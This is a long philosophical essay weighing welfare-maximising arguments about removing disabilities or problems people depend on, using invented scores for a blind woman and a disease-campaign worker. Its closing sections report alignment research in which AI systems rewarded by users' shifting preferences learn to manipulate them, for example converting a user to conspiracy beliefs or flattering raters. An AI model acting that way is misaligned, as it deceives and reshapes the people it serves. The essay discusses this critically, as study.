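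Špinka and Wemelsfelder, in *Environmental Challenge and Animal Agency*, think challenges benefit animals by letting them act for themselves and become more competent. SEFARI (2025), a group of Scottish research institutes, similarly argues in a policy brief that play and exploration can be fun at the time and also teach animals skills for coping with later difficulties. The size of these benefits is less clear. Clark (2017) noted that studies of mental challenges for captive animals had become much more common, particularly on farms, but that nobody had combined their results in an up-to-date analysis.

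A challenge can also do harm. Almost any puzzle is likely to frustrate an animal at first, and one that it lacks the skill or means to solve will keep frustrating it. *From operant learning to cognitive enrichment in farm animal housing* therefore says that the animal must get a reward it wants for coping with the task. Citing a 2007 review by Cheryl Meehan and Joy Mench, it adds that the animal's motivation has to last. That can be difficult because animals may lose interest in a puzzle once they get better at it. Keepers can vary the puzzle or the times when it is available, but they have to keep it solvable.

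People react badly to failure too. Norton and colleagues cite research in which people brooded more over tasks they had failed to complete, and felt worse for it. They warn companies not to give customers anything too difficult to finish.

### From a short task to a long career

Owen's campaign lasted twenty-eight years, and people died when it went badly, which makes it very different from a fifteen-minute walk. If anything, the experiments suggest that a long struggle without progress would have been bad for him. People can also satisfy a need for activity without anybody being ill, as they did in the experiments by walking, folding paper and rebuilding a bracelet, and as they could with games in a world where nothing needed doing. If Owen's welfare depended on the disease only because it kept him busy, a welfare maximiser should find him something else to do.

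The same tasks are too trivial to show whether such a substitute would be enough. No one depended on the students' storage boxes, so the experiments can't measure what Owen would lose by no longer being needed. Researchers could study that loss without harming anyone. When a campaign closes, they could offer a randomly chosen group of its workers immediate help finding a new role, offer the rest the same help a year later, and compare how the two groups fare during that year.

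Beth's blindness isn't a task she is working on, so a need for challenge gives her no reason to stay blind. If the challenge of learning to see attracts her, the surgeon should tell her whether she is likely to master it, since S.B. never fully did.

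## How a welfare maximiser should weigh the loss

A welfare maximiser estimates how well everyone affected would fare in each future year under each option, adds up the estimates, and chooses the option with the highest total. Owen's welfare and Beth's count the same as anyone else's.

Besides keeping a problem or removing it at once, a welfare maximiser could prepare people before removing it, remove it slowly, or supply a substitute for what it gave them. An official who ignores these options may keep a disease going to prevent a loss that six months' retraining would have prevented with less harm.

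Nobody can measure welfare precisely enough to follow the rule exactly, and comparing welfare between people is even harder. The figures below are invented, but they help show which facts the decision depends on.

### Beth's operation

Suppose Beth's life scores 7 out of 10 in every year she stays blind. If she has the operation, it scores 3 in each of the first two years and 7.5 a year after that. If she prepares first, perhaps by talking to former patients and securing her job, each of the first two years scores 5 instead.

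| Years Beth has left | Stays blind | Operation | Operation with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 51 | 55 |
| 15 | 105 | 103.5 | 107.5 |
| 30 | 210 | 216 | 220 |

Without preparation, she loses four points in each of the first two years after the operation, or eight in all. She then gains half a point a year, so she needs another sixteen years to make up the loss and breaks even eighteen years after surgery. Preparation halves the loss, so she breaks even after ten years. She will probably live that long if she is forty-five, but probably not if she is eighty. The trials of preparation for brain surgery were small or disappointing, so she shouldn't rely on the ten-year figure.

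She also shouldn't assume that the operation will work. Like S.B., she might never see well enough to enjoy it, and her score might then settle at 5 instead of 7.5. Even with preparation, her thirty-year total would in that case be 150. Staying blind gives her 210, so she risks losing 60 points to gain 10. The operation raises her expected total only if the chance of the bad result is below one in seven.

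Averages can hide risks of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability describes two hypothetical life-saving procedures that do about the same harm on average. One always leaves the patient's limbs moderately stiff. The other usually does no harm, but leaves 2% of patients totally paralysed and in severe chronic pain. Patients might reasonably differ over which to choose, but someone who maximises average welfare has to treat the two procedures as equally good. He can take a patient's fear into account only if the fear itself makes her life worse.

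If the surgeon can treat one eye first, Beth could find out what seeing is like before deciding about the other. But the colostomy patients who were waiting for a reversal didn't grow happier as the others did, and Beth might likewise put off getting used to her new life until the second operation.

The rule also counts other people's welfare. If Beth's husband would be 0.2 points a year happier with a sighted wife, that adds six points over thirty years, as much as Beth gains from an unprepared operation. Many people will feel that his wishes shouldn't count for so much in a decision about her eyes.

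### Owen's campaign

Suppose that ending the parasitic disease would give each of 1,000 patients 20 points of welfare over the rest of their lives, while each of 40 relief workers would lose 5 points, even with the best available substitute. The patients would gain 20,000 points and the workers would lose 200. To match the patients' gain, each worker would have to lose 500 points. But if each year is scored from 0 to 10, a worker with thirty years to live could lose at most 300.

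Five points count the same whether Owen or a patient loses them. The patients' interests outweigh his because there are more patients and each has more at stake. The totals would be equal only if 4,000 workers, four for every patient, each lost as much as Owen.

Suppose that curing the disease would lose each worker 30 points if they got no help, and that a pension, retraining and a new post would restore 25. Those 25 points are a reason to provide the help, but not to keep the disease, since the workers can have them without it. Only the remaining 5 points, which no substitute can restore, count in favour of keeping it.

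But help costs money. Helping all forty workers would add 1,000 points of welfare. If the same money could cure sixty people of another illness, at 20 points each, it would add 1,200. A maximiser would then spend it on the sixty and leave the workers with their loss, which seems a shabby way to treat people after decades of service. He could argue for helping the workers on the grounds that agencies that abandon their staff will struggle to recruit, but if that turns out to be false, he has to accept leaving them without help.

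Ending the disease slowly would give the workers time to adjust, but the patients would benefit later. If each patient gains their 20 points at a rate of one a year, the patients would together lose 1,000 points for each year of delay, five times what all the workers stand to lose. Even if a delay spared the workers their whole loss, it would do more harm than good if it lasted longer than about ten weeks. It would be better to start retraining the workers now, while the last patients are still being treated.

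The totals get closer as a campaign nears its end. When only ten patients are left, curing them is worth 200 points, which is what the workers lose. But a maximiser must also count people who would catch the disease later. If ten people a year would catch it over the next thirty years, and each would lose 20 points, eradication is worth another 6,000 points.

### People who are not yet attached

The figures for Beth would differ if she were a week old. As Ness and Barclay concede, a newborn has no transition costs. If sight is worth half a point a year, a baby who gains it at once is 40 points better off over eighty years. A maximiser could therefore recommend the operation for a baby and advise a woman of eighty against it, without implying anything about how good a blind person's life can be.

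Ness and Barclay don't think parents always have to choose the treatment, even if it would make the child somewhat better off. Few people object when parents move to another town, hire a nanny or spend less on music lessons, even if this leaves their children somewhat worse off. Most parents who would choose to have a disabled child are disabled themselves, and may hope to share a language or a community with the child. A maximiser would count the pleasure that both the parents and the child get from sharing these things. But he couldn't agree that parents may knowingly choose a worse result overall, because his rule doesn't allow anyone to do so.

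Sparing babies the problem can harm people who are already attached to it. If surgeons treated every blind baby, Beth's walking club would get no young members, and in time she might have nobody to teach braille to. Suppose a hundred blind adults each lost one point of welfare as their community shrank. Treating three babies would more than make up for that. The adults' loss is therefore a reason to support the club, perhaps by inviting sighted walkers, but not a reason to leave babies untreated.

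The campaign can also avoid putting more people in Owen's position. With about a year to go, it could hire new staff on short contracts and teach them skills that other employers want. A 22-year-old recruit would then be less likely to build her life around a disease that will be gone before she turns 24.

### Whose ratings should decide

Health services have to make such comparisons for thousands of patients at a time. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in a state rated 0.6 as 0.6. The result can depend heavily on who rates the states.

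Suppose a cure gives people twenty years of full health. If patients rate life with their condition at 0.9, each of those years is worth an extra 0.1, and the cure is worth 2 QALYs. If the public rates the same condition at 0.6, the cure is worth 8 QALYs. If the cure costs £120,000, that is £60,000 per QALY on the patients' ratings and £15,000 on the public's. A health service willing to pay up to £30,000 per QALY would buy the cure only if it used the public's ratings.

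The effect reverses for treatments that keep people alive without curing them. Twenty more years with the condition are worth 18 QALYs if patients rate it and only 12 if the public does. A disabled person might therefore want the service to use patients' ratings when her life is in danger and the public's when she hopes for a cure. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles and found that supporters of each source of ratings claimed that using it was better for patients. Helgesson and colleagues rightly point out that whether a source benefits patients has nothing to do with which ratings are more accurate.

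The main argument for asking patients is that they know what their condition is like. Healthy people tend to dwell on the moment of falling ill and forget what the illness would leave untouched. They also miss differences between severe conditions. Helgesson and colleagues report that someone in normal health may see little difference between being paralysed on one side and being paralysed and unable to speak, while the difference is enormous to a patient.

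The main argument against asking patients is that they have adapted, but adapting can mean several things. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues say in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* that some of these are admirable. A cyclist who becomes paralysed may take up wheelchair exercise, or get much better at using the strength he still has. Other patients refuse to admit how ill they are, forget what full health would let them do, or stop expecting much from life.

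These differences matter when valuing a cure. The cyclist's new sport has made his life better, so a cure has less to add. A man who has forgotten what it is like to climb stairs may be just as content, but he will probably underestimate what a cure would do for him. A hedonist can count both men's contentment in full and still distrust the second man's estimate of how much a cure would help.

It may also seem unfair that people who have worked hard to adapt get less priority for treatment as a result. A maximiser has to accept this if the treatment would do them less good, though he can point out that they are better off in the meantime.

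Menzel and colleagues conclude that a health service shouldn't rely on patients or the public alone. They allow that members of the public may be the best judges of what society values, as long as they clearly understand how patients who have adapted see their own lives. Helgesson and colleagues lean towards patients because patients are better informed. Taxpayers may have a right to decide how to spend their money, but that doesn't make them good judges of what an illness is like. Patients also don't seem to exaggerate to get treatment, since they often rate life with their condition as better than the public does, which weakens the case for treating them.

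Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, object to relying on preferences at all. They argue that how much people want an outcome is a poor guide to how it feels. On this view, it would be better to measure how Beth feels as she goes about her day than to ask either her or her neighbours how many years of life they would give up for sight, because their answers would be preferences.

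A hedonist should agree, but others may not. Preferences are a poor measure of welfare if people sometimes choose what is bad for them, but *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* points out that measuring happiness has drawbacks too. People with serious chronic illnesses often become very happy, so a government that measured only happiness might conclude that preventing those illnesses does little good.

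Countries differ on whose ratings to use. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* contrasts Britain, where members of the public usually rate conditions they have only read about, with Sweden, where the agency that decides on subsidies for medicines recommends asking people about their own health. It adds that patients don't always give the higher rating, because both the direction and the size of the difference depend on whether the problem is physical or mental.

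Even two sets of ratings from the public can lead to different decisions. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, commissioned a study of what would happen if it adopted a newer set. The typical gain in QALYs fell by 37% for medicines that improve people's lives without lengthening them, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, and rose by about 14% for cancer medicines. The 37% figure comes from only ten past appraisals, and many of the gains were tiny to begin with. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new ratings, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

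The simple calculation assumes that patients are in full health from the day of the cure, whoever does the rating. But people who have come to depend on a problem may need time to adjust to losing it. Suppose they spend the first two years adjusting, at 0.5. Each patient then loses one QALY, so the cure is worth 1 QALY instead of 2 on the patients' ratings, and 7 instead of 8 on the public's. The transition matters most where people were already living well, and a service that uses the public's ratings could easily overlook it.

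Patients may also want the money spent on something else. Ness and Barclay mention a documentary in which people with muscular dystrophy objected to fundraising that went mostly towards finding a cure. They would have preferred better wheelchairs, more accessible jobs and research on how to live longer with the condition. A maximiser should compare a cure with these alternatives as well as with doing nothing.

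### Preferences that might not count

Forty workers can't outweigh a thousand patients, but enough workers could outweigh a few patients. If 5,000 people each lost 5 points when doctors cured the last ten patients, and nobody else would ever catch the disease, a welfare maximiser would leave those ten ill. One way to avoid this result is to exclude some preferences from the sum.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians want to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require anyone to help him hurt someone else. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended filtering out some preferences before a society adds them up. He thought people do some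 of this filtering themselves, because in public debate they hold back wishes they would be ashamed to defend.

Owen bears the patients no ill will, so Harsanyi's reason doesn't apply to him. Suppose he hears that a new vaccine has wiped out the disease overnight. He may be sad that his work is over, but he would be glad to hear that he was needed in another job. A sadist would also be sad, but because the patients had stopped suffering, and only someone else's pain could console him.

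Goodin's idea comes closer to identifying what might be wrong with Owen's wishes. Owen could ask a village meeting for a pension or a teaching post, but he couldn't decently ask the villagers to stay ill another year so that he could go on treating them. If he has that wish, there is a case for not counting it. But the case doesn't extend to his wish for useful work or his pride in having been good at it. A filter that removed every satisfaction that depends on someone else's misfortune would also remove the satisfaction that nurses and firefighters take in their work.

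Excluding a preference doesn't make anyone less unhappy when it is frustrated. If Owen becomes depressed after the eradication, a hedonist has to count his depression, whatever wish caused it, and so does anyone else who thinks misery is bad in itself. Harsanyi's method suits a theory on which welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, but even then it gives up part of the simple idea that we should maximise welfare.

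If the 5,000 workers' loss were irreparable and nobody else were affected, a maximiser who won't exclude anything would have to keep the ten patients ill. He can say that the example is unrealistic, because people who depend on a disease can nearly always find something else to do, and a policy of keeping patients ill for other people's benefit would frighten everyone who might fall ill. These are good reasons not to worry about the example in practice, but most people would still, understandably, take it as a reason to reject the rule.

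### When removing a disability is wrong

Ness and Barclay argue that removing a disability can be wrong for some of the same reasons as causing one. The person may suffer badly during the transition. Mike May, who coped better than many, found the first few months of sight exhausting because there was so much to take in, and clearer vision might have given him even more.

Most people think it is worse to cause a disability than to remove one. Ness and Barclay give four reasons why losing a disability may be an easier transition than gaining one. Society suits non-disabled people better. Many disabled people were once non-disabled and can go back to things they used to love. Some can keep much of what they had, as when a deaf woman who gains hearing goes on signing with her friends. And people usually choose to lose a disability, so they are ready for the change.

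Only some of this would help Beth. Her town would be easier for her, and she could still read braille and go walking with her club. But she has no sighted life to return to. She would be better prepared for the change if she had chosen it, though S.B. badly wanted to see and was still miserable afterwards.

A maximiser can accept all of this, because transition costs are losses of welfare and he has already counted them. Beth needs ten or eighteen years to make up for them. If she has only eight years left, he will agree with Ness and Barclay that the surgeon shouldn't operate. But he disagrees when they argue that removing a disability can be wrong even if it would make the person better off.

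### Attachments that people would not exchange

That second argument rests on special connections, an idea that Ness and Barclay take from the philosopher Dan Moller. His main example is love. You could have been happy with many other people, and you might have been happier with one of them than with your partner. You can believe this and still rationally stay, even if you expect that leaving would make you better off in the end.

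Moller thinks people become attached to activities in the same way. Ness and Barclay imagine a man whose friendships and memories are bound up with hiking and birdwatching. It wouldn't be irrational for him to keep birdwatching even if he knew he would come to enjoy wheelchair basketball and music more. By the same reasoning, a wheelchair basketball player can reasonably decline to walk, and Beth can decline to see, without working out which life would have higher welfare.

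The maximiser can reply that attachments like these are good for people. Someone who was always ready to swap her husband for a better one would be a poor wife and probably lonely. So people may do best if they stop calculating once they have found something worth keeping, and a maximiser should encourage them to. He can go further on a desire theory. If Beth wants above all to go on living the life she has, losing it frustrates a strong desire, and her welfare as a sighted woman may be lower than an outsider would guess.

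These replies cover most real cases, but they don't quite answer Moller. He describes someone who would be better off changing, even after every effect has been counted, but who still has reason to stay as she is. The maximiser has to deny that her reason is good enough. That seems wrong to me in the case of a marriage, and I can't see why a life built around blindness should be different.

Ness and Barclay accept that cutting someone off from what they are attached to could be justified if the attachment did them enough harm. Owen's attachment to the campaign is an even weaker reason to keep the disease, because keeping it would harm the patients rather than Owen. His attachment can justify his sadness, or his turning down a better-paid job with another agency, but it can't justify even one extra infection.

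### Keeping what is valuable

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude to valuable things in general. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it is that thing, not only because of how much value it has. A museum that cared only about the amount of value would burn a good painting whenever it could get a slightly better one by doing so. Cohen thought this would show that the museum didn't value the painting.

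Braille, sign languages and the skills of Owen's trade might all deserve to survive for this reason. Suppose treating every blind baby eventually left nobody who reads by touch. Everyone might be a little better off, but something valuable would be lost. A welfare maximiser can count that loss only if somebody minds. He still has practical reasons to be careful, since a lost language is very hard to revive and people may later want it.

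But Cohen's argument does not support keeping the disease or leaving babies blind. He wanted to conserve things that are good in themselves, and he denied that this gave anyone a reason to conserve injustice. He also allowed that a large enough gain could justify a loss. Someone who agrees with him can write down what Owen knows about tracing outbreaks, and teach braille to sighted children, without wanting anyone to be ill or blind.

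### Consent

Suppose Beth has refused the operation, but a surgeon could restore her sight while she is unconscious for an appendectomy. On the figures above, she would get 216 points over thirty years instead of 210. If those figures are complete, the rule requires the surgeon to go ahead. Nearly everyone would think that seriously wrong. Barnes, whose view Ness and Barclay adopt here, counts interfering with people without their consent as a reason against causing a disability, and that reason applies equally to removing one.

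The maximiser will answer that the figures are incomplete. Beth would be furious. If her anger took just 0.3 points a year from her life, she would lose 9 points over thirty years and be worse off than before. Other patients would be afraid to go to hospital. Beth also knows far more about her life than the surgeon does, so her refusal is evidence that his estimate is too high. Virgil had no strong wish to see. He let others decide, and he later raged at having been pushed into it.

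For these reasons, a sensible maximiser would tell surgeons never to operate on a competent adult who refuses. His rule would then almost always agree with ordinary medical ethics, though for a different reason. He thinks the surgeon is wrong to operate because forced operations tend to turn out badly, whereas Beth objects because the eyes are hers, and she would still object if she turned out to like seeing.

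Ness and Barclay also agree with the philosopher Greg Bognar that a person's consent doesn't by itself justify doing her serious harm. If Beth were eighty and eager for the operation, her surgeon should still tell her that she might not live long enough to benefit.

Owen's consent has a much smaller role than Beth's. Beth can refuse the operation because it would be done to her. In Owen's case the patients would be the ones treated, so it is they who must agree. His employers owe him notice and a say in what he does next, but he has no right to veto other people's recovery.

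## Changing the person instead of the problem

A patient who hates being ill would stop hating it if doctors cured him, or if a drug could make him content to be ill. Another drug might help Owen, who wouldn't need a new post if he no longer wanted to be needed. A welfare maximiser who could alter desires would have to consider both drugs.

Suppose one of Owen's patients has a desire of strength 10 to be well. On the simple desire theory, which subtracts the strength of frustrated desires from that of satisfied ones, the patient scores −10 while ill and +10 after recovering. If a drug replaced this desire with one of strength 12 for the life he already has, he would score +12 while still ill. Owen's own wish to go on fighting the disease counts for −6 once it has been eradicated. A drug that erased the wish would raise this to 0, and one that replaced it with an equally strong wish to garden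 would raise it to +6. On this theory, the best drug is therefore the one that produces the strongest desires that circumstances can satisfy.

The illness can still lower the patient's welfare in other ways. If it kills him at thirty, he loses decades of satisfied desires, so a cure would probably be better than the drug. The drug would also have to deal with his pain, because wanting pain to stop is itself a strong desire. The drug compares best with a cure when the problem is painless and doesn't shorten life, like Beth's blindness.

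### Replacing desires and attachments

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he loves his spouse, Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove these desires and make him want only casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television. Taking it would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the example so that the pill makes him want only to read about science. He would leave Sam and his career and read happily all day. He isn't deceived, and the pill would make his already happy life happier.

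If more satisfaction always makes a life better, he would be better off taking the pill. What he gives up counts too, but his gains are larger by assumption. New desires also seem to benefit people in ordinary cases. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, mentions Heathwood's example of introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that the friend comes to love. Dietz adds that someone who cares about hardly anything seems to lack something. Death also seems bad for a carefree teenager with no plans, largely because of things he would have come to want.

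The political philosopher John Rawls objected that this kind of theory turns us into "bare persons", who would abandon any attachment or loyalty for a life with more satisfaction. As we have seen, people may have reason to keep an attachment that lowers their welfare. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* goes further, claiming that if Arneson would rather honour his attachments, the pill would lower his welfare.

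A utilitarian might answer that people often misjudge what is good for them. A smoker, for example, may ignore how much he will later regret smoking. But the smoker will have that regret if he keeps smoking, whereas the desires that favour the pill will exist only if Arneson takes it, so if he refuses, he neglects no one's wishes.

Two other ways of arguing against the pill don't explain why we should keep it from someone for his own sake. The first accepts that the pill would be better for Arneson but forbids anyone to give it to him without his consent. This rule also gives me no reason to stop someone else from giving it to him, because it only limits what I may do. The second says that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson himself says that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then we would have no reason,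 for the friend's sake, to knock the pill out of his hand.

The objection to replacement is strongest when the old desires could still be satisfied. It is weaker for Owen, who can't go on fighting the disease once it has gone, than for Arneson, who can go on loving Sam. Helping Owen lose the wish to fight would be kind if he asked for help, but secretly erasing the wish because that costs less than a pension would be quite different.

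### Satisfying desires without creating them

Brian Barry, another political philosopher, replied to Rawls that someone can value satisfying desires without valuing the creation of new desires that will be satisfied. In Barry's slogan, which Dietz quotes, we can be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Views of this kind are called preference-affecting.

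Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the view that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Only frustrated preferences make a difference, so he calls the view antifrustrationism. In one of his examples, we give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want a particular tree in Sydney to be red, and we also paint that tree red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour.

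A stricter version counts only the desires someone had before the change, and counts them as frustrated even if the person no longer has them. The table applies these views to Owen's patient.

| What happens to the patient | Simple total | Fehige's view | Earlier desires only |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays ill and wants to be well | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Doctors cure him | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| A drug erases his wish to be well | 0 | 0 | −10 |
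| A drug makes him want the life he has | +12 | 0 | −10 |

Fehige's view gives nobody a reason to create a desire, but only the stricter version favours curing the patient over erasing his wish. On Fehige's view, erasing the wish does as much good as granting it, because either way he has no frustrated desire.

However, the stricter version has implausible results too. Dietz imagines that someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not have benefited her, but now that she wants the book, she surely benefits from getting it. A bystander who knew about the hypnotist's plan could also have benefited her by ordering the book in advance. If only her earlier desires count, neither the book nor the advance order benefits her.

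One fix is to count only the desires that will exist whatever the person deciding does. The bystander can then count the new desire, but the hypnotist can't, because its existence depends on his choice. But if desires that depend on the hypnotist's choice never count, he does her no harm by making her want something she can never have. Dietz thinks it plausible that creating a frustrated desire harms people, and that this gives us some reason to treat creating a satisfied one as a benefit. He argues that every version he considers of the preference-affecting view has significant drawbacks.

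A compromise would count new desires but let them outweigh existing ones only if the gain were large. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* rejects this because a big enough gain would still justify imposing the pill on Arneson. The compromise does explain why a new hobby can be a benefit and why Arneson needn't leave Sam for a slightly happier life. But nothing seems to determine how large the gain must be.

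### Beth before and after

An operation on Beth's eyes could change her desires even if no one intends it to. She may come to care about painting and lose interest in braille. Terlazzo's point that a life can be good for someone as judged at one time and bad as judged at another would then apply to a choice Beth has yet to make.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices of this kind. An experience is epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Paul's best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love it, but they are judging by vampire tastes, which you can't imagine. Sight might transform Beth in both ways. Former patients can tell her how satisfied they are, but she doesn't know whether she wants to become someone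 who would be satisfied with such a life.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Beth could reasonably answer either way. A welfare maximiser can't decide on that basis, because he needs an estimate of welfare and curiosity doesn't provide one. He could still use other patients' records, as doctors do when a patient can't imagine a treatment's effects, but the records for operations like Beth's are few and mixed.

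Perhaps Beth should ask whether she will be glad afterwards. People often reason this way, and Harman (2009) gives a harmless example in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

Harman's main counterexample concerns parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They could give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they don't, he will probably grow into a happy deaf man whose friendships and character owe a lot to his deafness. They will love him as he is, and be glad they didn't make him into someone very different. She thinks they should choose the implant anyway.

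She traces the mistake to a principle called "Reflection for Desires". Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should have it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because the aim of belief is always truth. But what we can reasonably prefer also depends on whom we love. In twenty years Stevie's parents will love a particular deaf man, and that love will make their preference reasonable even if hearing would have been better for him. They can't love that man yet, so they don't have that reason now.

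Predicting that you would be glad whichever choice you made doesn't make both choices reasonable. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old who would love a child she had now, and would also love a different child she had in her twenties. It would still be unreasonable for her to have a child at fourteen. Lenman's story about marrying Bertha led to a similar conclusion about gratitude.

Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing. Barnes would dispute this, but Harman's objection to the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Even if deafness is no worse, the parents' future love for a deaf man isn't a reason to refuse the implant now.

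Her argument applies to Beth's case in three ways. First, if Beth is glad that nobody gave her sight as a baby, that doesn't show that surgeons should leave other babies blind. Second, her own surgeon can't show that she should have the operation just by promising that she will be glad afterwards, because it matters why former patients are glad. Their gladness is evidence that sight is useful if they are glad because they can cross roads safely, but it has little bearing on Beth's decision if they are glad because they married someone they met while learning to see. Third, Beth already has the friends and habits that make her attached to a blind life, so her preference for it can be reasonable now in a way that a preference for Stevie's deafness isn't.

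*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises Richard Pettigrew's view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) as being that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves.

Suppose that by Beth's past and present values, life as a blind woman scores 7 and life with sight scores 5. If she stays blind, she will go on scoring that life 7, so the total is 7 whatever the weights. If she has the operation, her future self will score life with sight 8. When the future self has a share *w* of the total weight, the operation scores:

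5 × (1 − *w*) + 8 × *w* = 5 + 3*w*

This exceeds 7 only if *w* is more than two-thirds. With equal weights for the three selves, the operation scores 6, so Beth should decline it. The method makes the disagreement between her selves explicit, but the answer depends on the weights, which are hard to choose without already favouring one self. It also assumes that an 8 from one self means the same as an 8 from another.

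### When a system can change what people want

The same question arises in AI design. Designers often train a system to maximise a reward, a score for what it does, and usually assume that the person it serves has fixed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making choices in steps. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state.

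Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, so two versions of one person can score the same step differently. The action affects the next θ as well as the next *s*. A designer must therefore decide which θ's reward function to use for each step. The options include the person's initial θ, their θ at that step, and the θ they end up with.

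These can recommend three different policies even in a simple invented example. A system looks after a man with an incurable illness for two years. Each year it can leave him alone or put him through a tedious course of persuasion. The course makes him content to be ill by the end of that year, and his contentment lasts one more year, or longer if the system repeats the course. In his ordinary state, he gives a year of being left alone 5 points and a year of persuasion 3. In his contented state, he gives them 10 and 6.

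| Policy | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone in both years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Persuade him in year 1 only | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Persuade him in year 2 only | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuade him in both years | 6 | 9 | 12 |

If the system goes by his initial preferences, it should leave him alone. If it goes by his current preferences, it should persuade him in the first year, so that he enjoys the second (3 + 10 = 13). If it goes by his final preferences, it should persuade him in the second year, so that he looks back on both years contentedly (10 + 6 = 16).

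The man's ordinary self and his contented self would both rank leaving him alone first among the four policies, with scores of 10 and 20 respectively. The other policies win only because the system can choose which self does the scoring.

In other cases the earlier and later selves do disagree. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a believer. If the system scores each step by his preferences at that step, showing him the theories scores −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one. The total is positive by the third step, so a system that plans that far ahead will convert him. They prove that, in a broad class of two-preference cases, scoring this way rewards influence, given a long enough period, whenever the converted person would be more satisfied on average.

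Sticking to initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system started, it would keep him that way, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Sticking to initial preferences also doesn't always keep people as they are. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. If the system gets him to become one, he will hate it, and the system will keep pushing him to satisfy an ambition he no longer has.

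According to Carroll and colleagues, systems that recommend videos or articles often resemble the current-preference case, because they count clicks as they happen. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closer to the final-preference case, because people rate an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count and find faults in all of them. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. That protects the man with the incurable illness, but it often allows only doing nothing, as in Bob's case. If the surgeon followed it, he couldn't operate on Beth if any self she might become would rather he hadn't.

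### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will change people and propose five constraints on that change, which they call meta-preferences. The system mustn't put someone's short-term wants too much at odds with their deeper values, and the person must endorse the outcome on looking back. The system must limit how far and how fast it shifts preferences, compared with some baseline such as a human tutor's influence. It mustn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate. And when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

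Kanwal and Tran chose the constraints themselves and say that others could be reasonable, although the name suggests that each person sets their own limits, as Beth might by saying that nobody may try to make her dislike being blind. The constraints also have to be combined. Persuading the sick man in the second year passes the test of looking back, since he ends up content with everything. A strict limit on influence would rule that policy out, but it might also rule out helping an addict. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of not intervening is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful. They offer a mathematical sketch and haven't tested it.

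It is also hard to tell a change of mind from an unreliable answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, with 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, answers to the same pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average. Answers changed more often when the choice was hard.

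Some participants seemed to simplify their method over time and consider fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to vary at random. When simple AI models predicted participants' answers, their error rates were 5–16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones. The study couldn't establish which changes were legitimate. Someone may consider fewer facts because she has decided that the rest are irrelevant, or because she is tired. The participants were also judging strangers' claims to a kidney, not their own welfare. The practical lesson is to ask Beth more than once, and to ask for her reasons if her answer changes.

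Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns a picture of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. If the picture is out of date, the assistant pulls the user back towards their old values. For example, if a user's values have moved from 6 to 10 on some scale but the assistant's picture is still at 6, a pull of one quarter would move the user back to 9. They showed through mathematical analysis and simulations that a strong, fixed pull can trap people in values that no longer suit their circumstances. They recommend assistants that adapt, and cite Paul in support, since holding people to their present values could prevent transformative experiences.

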